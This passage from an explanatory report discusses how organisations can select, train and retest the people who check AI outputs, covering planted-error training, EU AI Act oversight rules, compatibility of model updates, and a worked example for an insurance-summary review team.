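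They tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people in each condition looked for traffic lights in blurred photos taken from a car. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Some participants saw recommendations on whether to use the model's answer as they worked. Everyone, with or without lessons, first read a summary of how accurate the model was overall and on certain kinds of cases.

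| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Same, with recommendations but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Same, with both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, the only statistically significant improvement over working with the model without lessons. Participants also chose the model's answer more often (26% of the time, up from 17%). But people and the model were about equally accurate, so following it more often at random would have left accuracy near 79%. The participants must have gotten better either at choosing when to follow it or at seeing traffic lights in blurred photos.

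It is less clear whether the descriptions helped. Another group took lessons with examples and feedback but no descriptions, on regions found by a different algorithm, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already showed people when it was unsure, and that the model was too much better than the participants at answering the questions for the lessons to help. Knowing a model's weak subjects is of little use to someone who is even weaker in them. If the model gets 50% of law questions right and a person gets 40%, the person should still accept its answers. The participants may therefore have learned something about the model that their scores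 didn't reflect.

On-screen recommendations without prior lessons seemed to lower exam scores by about five points, though this may be chance. They also added about six seconds per question. On traffic lights, people who had both lessons and recommendations scored lower than those who had only the lessons.

Preparing the lessons also takes more work when the model is very accurate. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, an organisation has to check 1,000 outputs to find about ten errors, but every overseer can then learn from all ten.

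### Errors that nobody has found yet

A course built from known errors can't show people errors that nobody has discovered. It may make them worse at noticing such errors if they search only for the kinds they have practised finding.

Baggage screening has the same difficulty, because a homemade bomb can look like almost anything. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues tried teaching novices what harmless objects look like, so that anything unfamiliar would stand out. They divided 60 people into three groups. Each group sorted 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories and was given the right answer every time. One group saw only threats, one saw only safe items, and one saw half of each. All three groups then judged 168 packed bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training.

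People trained on safe items discriminated better than those trained on threats. Some of the safe items from training reappeared in the bags, but on bags with no more than one such item, the group trained on safe items still had a d′ of 1.34, compared with 0.81 for the group trained on threats, so the reappearing items don't explain the result. People trained on both kinds of item also did better than those trained only on threats.

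The training also shifted people's thresholds. Each group tended to report the kind of item it had practised on, so people trained on safe items leaned towards calling a bag safe. Airports would have to correct that tendency before using the method. The participants were novices, whereas professional screeners already see harmless bags all day.

Overseers likewise see many correct outputs, but usually nobody labels them as correct. The approach also works only if errors look different from correct outputs, and a wrong dose in a medical summary can look exactly like a right one. To catch the wrong dose, the overseer has to compare the summary with the patient's record.

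### When to repeat the training

Training can wear off, especially if the failures it covered never come up at work. The experiments on the life-support system suggest that a refresher should make people deal with the failures again, including at least one for each function of the model. Repeating a written warning would probably achieve little, since 80% of the students who had only the warning overlooked the first missed fault.

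It is harder to say how often overseers need this training. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, trust in the aid fell sharply after its first failure, then recovered slowly over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses. People who had seen the early failure still checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference lasted for the whole session. This suggests that careful habits can survive a return of trust. But the session lasted only about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues warn that such effects develop over months or years in real work. Asking overseers how much they trust a model would be a poor way to decide who needs a refresher, since trust and checking can change separately.

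Planted errors can continuously refresh an overseer's training. An overseer who reviews 200 outputs a week would see about 10,400 between annual courses. With one planted error a week, the overseer would usually see a known failure every 200 outputs or so and have half a percent more work. If the model can fail in five important ways and the planted errors rotate among them, each kind will appear about every five weeks.

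If an overseer approves a planted error, the organisation has to stop it from taking effect. Threat image projection does this by revealing the answer straight away. The organisation also has to keep the collection of planted errors up to date, because errors copied from last year's model may train people to look for mistakes that the current one no longer makes.

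## Recruiting, preparing and retesting overseers

An organisation that relies on overseers must decide whom to appoint, how to prepare them and when to retest them. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the first two, but an organisation could meet them on paper without knowing whether its overseers catch any errors.

### What the AI Act requires

The most direct rule is Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use systems the Act classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. It does not require a test. The quotation is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks this year's changes. Article 3 defines about 70 terms, but not competence. Article 26(2) lists training separately from competence, which suggests that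 long experience can't replace training.

Article 14 mainly places duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must supply a system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since most students in the life-support study who received only a warning overlooked the first fault their aid missed.

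For some systems that identify people by biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately. Sydney's passport officers accepted 14% of photos that showed someone else. If two people each wrongly confirmed false matches at that rate, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only about 2% of them. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the true figure would be higher. National or EU law can waive the second check for police, migration and border authorities.

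Article 4 applies to AI systems in general. It used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, organisations only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must take people's experience into account when working out what those people still need to learn.

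The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

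### What official guidance adds

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of answers written before the amendment, confirms that organisations need not measure what their staff know or obtain certificates. People with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as AI-literate, depending on the tool, but the Commission doesn't say the same about people who have spent time using a model. It also says that people who check a system's output need skills specific to that system, and that giving them the instructions to read is not enough.

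Data protection authorities have gone further. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, calls for oversight that is proportionate to the risk, documented and backed by training. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist's main points include training based on realistic scenarios, reviews after failures and management metrics. An employer could choose the share of errors caught as one of those metrics, but DLA Piper's list doesn't mention it.

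Technical standards may eventually be more specific. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act, and delays in writing those standards were one reason for postponing the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard has appeared so far, on quality management, so none yet covers human oversight.

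EU law demands much more of airport screeners than of people who check high-risk AI systems. Many screeners must retrain and pass a test if they miss too much, but Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't require this of people who miss too many of an AI system's errors.

### Four ways to choose overseers

Employers therefore have to decide for themselves what competence means. They could judge it by candidates' skill in the task, time with the model, general knowledge of AI, or score on a work-sample test, in which candidates judge real outputs whose errors the employer already knows.

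| Basis for choosing | What it predicts | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Catching errors that a skilled person could see without knowing the model | High salaries, and often a long search | Experts still follow some wrong advice |
| Time with the model | Ease of use, and perhaps better answers from it | Almost nothing | It may reflect a habit of accepting, and updates make it obsolete |
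| General AI literacy | Understanding of how AI works | A short course or questionnaire | It doesn't show whether a person can spot a wrong output |
| Work-sample test | Discrimination on the kinds of error in the test | Checked cases, which need regular replacement | Short tests are imprecise, and people may try harder than they do at work |

Of the three credentials, domain expertise has the best evidence, since it helped radiologists given wrong advice and programmers faced with hidden defects. But employers often judge expertise by years in the job, which was unrelated to accuracy among the passport officers.

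There is much less evidence for choosing overseers by how long they have used a model. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference to whether people caught hidden defects, and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Longer use may be a reasonable qualification for people who write their own prompts, since Anthropic's longer-term users got somewhat better results.

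AI literacy is useful for basic warnings. For example, the Commission says employees who write advertisements with ChatGPT should know that it can hallucinate (make things up). But AI literacy has been a poor way to select overseers. Physicians trained in it still followed an AI's wrong advice, and people who rated their own understanding of AI highly overestimated their test scores by more than others did.

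A work sample directly measures a person's skill at the task, which varied widely between people in the passport studies. People who do well on such a test can also stay accurate later. Russell and colleagues chose most of their expert readers partly by testing them, and four of the five stayed accurate when the researchers switched to other models.

The test has to be long enough. If it has 100 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and a candidate rejects 28 of the wrong ones and six of the right ones, the candidate's d′ is 1.8, with a standard error of about 0.3. A test of this length can separate a good candidate from a poor one, but it can't reliably rank two good ones. It is also a poor guide to how readily the candidate will accept outputs at work, because a person who keeps finding errors will be more suspicious than one who finds two a week.

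The 60 correct outputs matter as much as the errors, because someone who rejects every output would get full marks on a test made up only of errors. CNIL, the French data protection authority, warns in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some people accept its suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

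### Personal traits

Employers might also select overseers partly by personality. One possible trait is need for cognition, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, though the recent evidence is mixed. People who scored higher on it resisted a persuasive AI somewhat better in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but in Biswas and colleagues' data the trait did not predict who would revise their estimate of an AI's accuracy after feedback.

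Being able to see another's perspective may help people work with a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with an AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with the AI, but no better alone. One plausible reason is that they noticed what information the model lacked and supplied it. That would help them get right answers from a model, but the study doesn't show that they were better at rejecting wrong ones.

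Even a trait that does predict good oversight may not help much with hiring. If a score has a correlation of *r* with performance on the job, and both follow a bell curve, then hiring the quarter of applicants with the highest scores raises average performance by

$$1.27\,r \text{ standard deviations}$$

On the passport office's candidate lists, one standard deviation in accuracy was about 16 percentage points. Recruiting with a personality questionnaire that has a 0.2 correlation with accuracy would therefore raise accuracy by about 4 points, and recruiting with a work sample that has a 0.6 correlation would raise it by about 12. Both correlations are assumptions, but a test that closely resembles the job usually predicts performance better than a personality trait does.

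### When a new model replaces the old one

Anyone who has learned where a model fails may have to relearn this when the developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions about them.

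The researchers tested this in the assembly-line game with Marvin. Workers judged 150 objects, and after the first 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, while for others it also introduced new ones. Workers whose update introduced no new errors earned more than workers who had no update. Those who faced new errors earned less than they would have if Marvin had stayed at 80%, although they partly recovered as they learned the new pattern.

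The game's payments show how this can happen. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither earn nor lose anything for checking. An extreme update would remove all the old errors and introduce new ones only on objects that Marvin used to get right.

| Strategy | Earnings per 100 objects before the update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a perfect rule for the old Marvin | 320 cents | 20 cents |
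| Accept everything | 0 cents | 100 cents |
| Follow a perfect rule for the new Marvin | – | 340 cents |

The experienced worker still checks 20 objects that Marvin now gets right and accepts 15 that it gets wrong. Until she notices the change, she does worse than a newcomer who accepts everything.

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

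$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Researchers retrained six simple models that predicted reoffending, loan defaults or deaths in hospital, using 25 times as much data. All six improved, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. The exact percentages are doubtful because the paper's verbal description of the score doesn't match its formula. On either definition, a score below 100% means the retrained model made errors that the original didn't.

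Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. A small penalty made the new models more compatible with little loss of performance, but a large one lowered their performance substantially more. An employer that buys a model from another company can't set that penalty, but it can run both versions on the same cases to see what has changed.

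### A programme for one team

Suppose ten people check a language model's summaries of insurance claims against the original files. The model might leave out a document, misstate a date or invent a payment. Each person checks 200 summaries a week at about two minutes each, which takes roughly a day. Serious errors appear in 1% of the summaries. The numbers below are one reasonable choice, and an employer could adjust them according to how much harm a missed error would do.

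In the entry test, candidates judge 100 summaries, 40 of which contain real errors the model has made before. They can consult the files and have about three hours. The employer appoints people with a high d′, a measure of how well they distinguish faulty summaries from sound ones, and looks at needless rejections separately. Candidates get no credit for experience with the model, since any useful knowledge should show up in their score.

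**Training on known failures.** The employer lists the model's main kinds of error, starting from the developer's description of the known circumstances that affect accuracy, which Article 13 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If there are five kinds, new overseers might judge 20 summaries for each, half of them correct, and see the correct answer after each one. The set should include omissions as well as false statements, because practice with one kind of failure did not protect the life-support students from the other.

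**Planted errors.** Each overseer gets four summaries a week that each contain a planted error, which adds 2% to the work. One a week would be enough for training, but would give only 13 results in three months. With so few results, an overseer who catches 70% of errors on average would have about a 1 in 16 chance of catching fewer than half in any three-month period. Four a week gives 52 results, and the same overseer would almost never fall below half, so the employer could fairly send anyone who does back for more training.

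The team can reuse the errors it catches as new errors to plant. If ten people review 2,000 summaries a week and find 70% of the roughly 20 errors in them, they will catch about 14. But the errors they catch are the easier ones, so planting only those would overstate how well everyone finds errors.

The software reveals each planted error as soon as the overseer has decided, and shows the passage in the file that contradicts the summary. For real summaries, a second person rechecks every rejection and a random 5% of the acceptances. The team will miss about six errors a week, so rechecking 5% of the acceptances will uncover about 16 a year. That is too few to judge any one person, but all ten overseers should see every one, because these are the errors that trained people overlook. Giving overseers only a summary of their own accuracy would be a poor substitute, since the radiologists who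 received one did not improve.

**Retesting at each update.** Before using a new version, the team runs it on 1,000 old claims and checks the results, which takes each person a little over three hours. Suppose the retest turns out as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 955 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 5 |

The new version makes 20 errors where the old one made 30, and its compatibility score is 98.5%, but 15 of those 20 errors are on claims that the old version got right. Those 15 should go into a short refresher if they share a pattern. Each overseer then takes a fresh form of the entry test that includes the new errors before working alone on the new version's summaries. Rerunning the model each month on some of the claims used to compare the two versions would help to catch changes that the developer hasn't announced.

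The evidence for these steps varies.

| Step | Direct evidence | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | People doing the same task differ greatly in accuracy | That a test of this kind picks better overseers of a language model |
| Training on known failures | It helped in the life-support and traffic-light experiments, but not with exam questions | That the benefit lasts for months at work |
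| Planted errors | People miss more targets when targets are rare | That four a week is enough to keep overseers alert |
| Feedback | People learned an AI's reliability when they saw the result of each decision | That a small sample of real errors, shared across a team, also helps |
| Retest at each update | Updates with new errors reduced people's earnings in the Marvin game | That a refresher and a test prevent the loss |

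Nobody appears to have followed a team through all five steps. An employer could test them by introducing them first to a randomly chosen half of its overseers and comparing how many real errors each half misses.

### What experience and automation do better

A serious weakness of this programme is that training on known failures goes out of date, just as experience does, and takes more time. If the developer updates the model every three months, each overseer in the example will spend nearly a day a quarter on checks and tests. With monthly updates, that would be close to three days a quarter, and the employer would probably start skipping the checks and tests. The employer might do better to teach habits that stay useful when the model changes, such as opening the original file before reading the summary.

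Experienced users may also notice faults that no course covers, as Allegheny County's call screeners and the Thai radiologists believed they had. An employer can test such beliefs. In the insurance team, a reviewer who suspects that the model mishandles joint policies could report it, and a colleague could test the model on 50 of them. If the suspicion is correct, the whole team would know within a week. Long-serving users are therefore worth consulting about what a course should cover, even if length of service is a poor way to choose overseers.

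Software can do some checks without a person. It can compare every date and payment in a summary with the file, and fatigue doesn't affect it. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Human testers did so much worse that relying on their approval alone for such commands would be hard to justify.

Automating part of the work makes the rest harder to oversee. If software removed 89% of the errors in the insurance summaries, each overseer would encounter about 11 real errors a year instead of 104, all of them errors that software can't detect. Overseers would then depend even more on planted errors for practice.

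An employer can't fully automate the oversight of a high-risk system. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that human oversight is a condition of complying with the Act, and that having a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The insurance team could still leave dates and sums to software and ask people to judge whether a summary describes the claim fairly.
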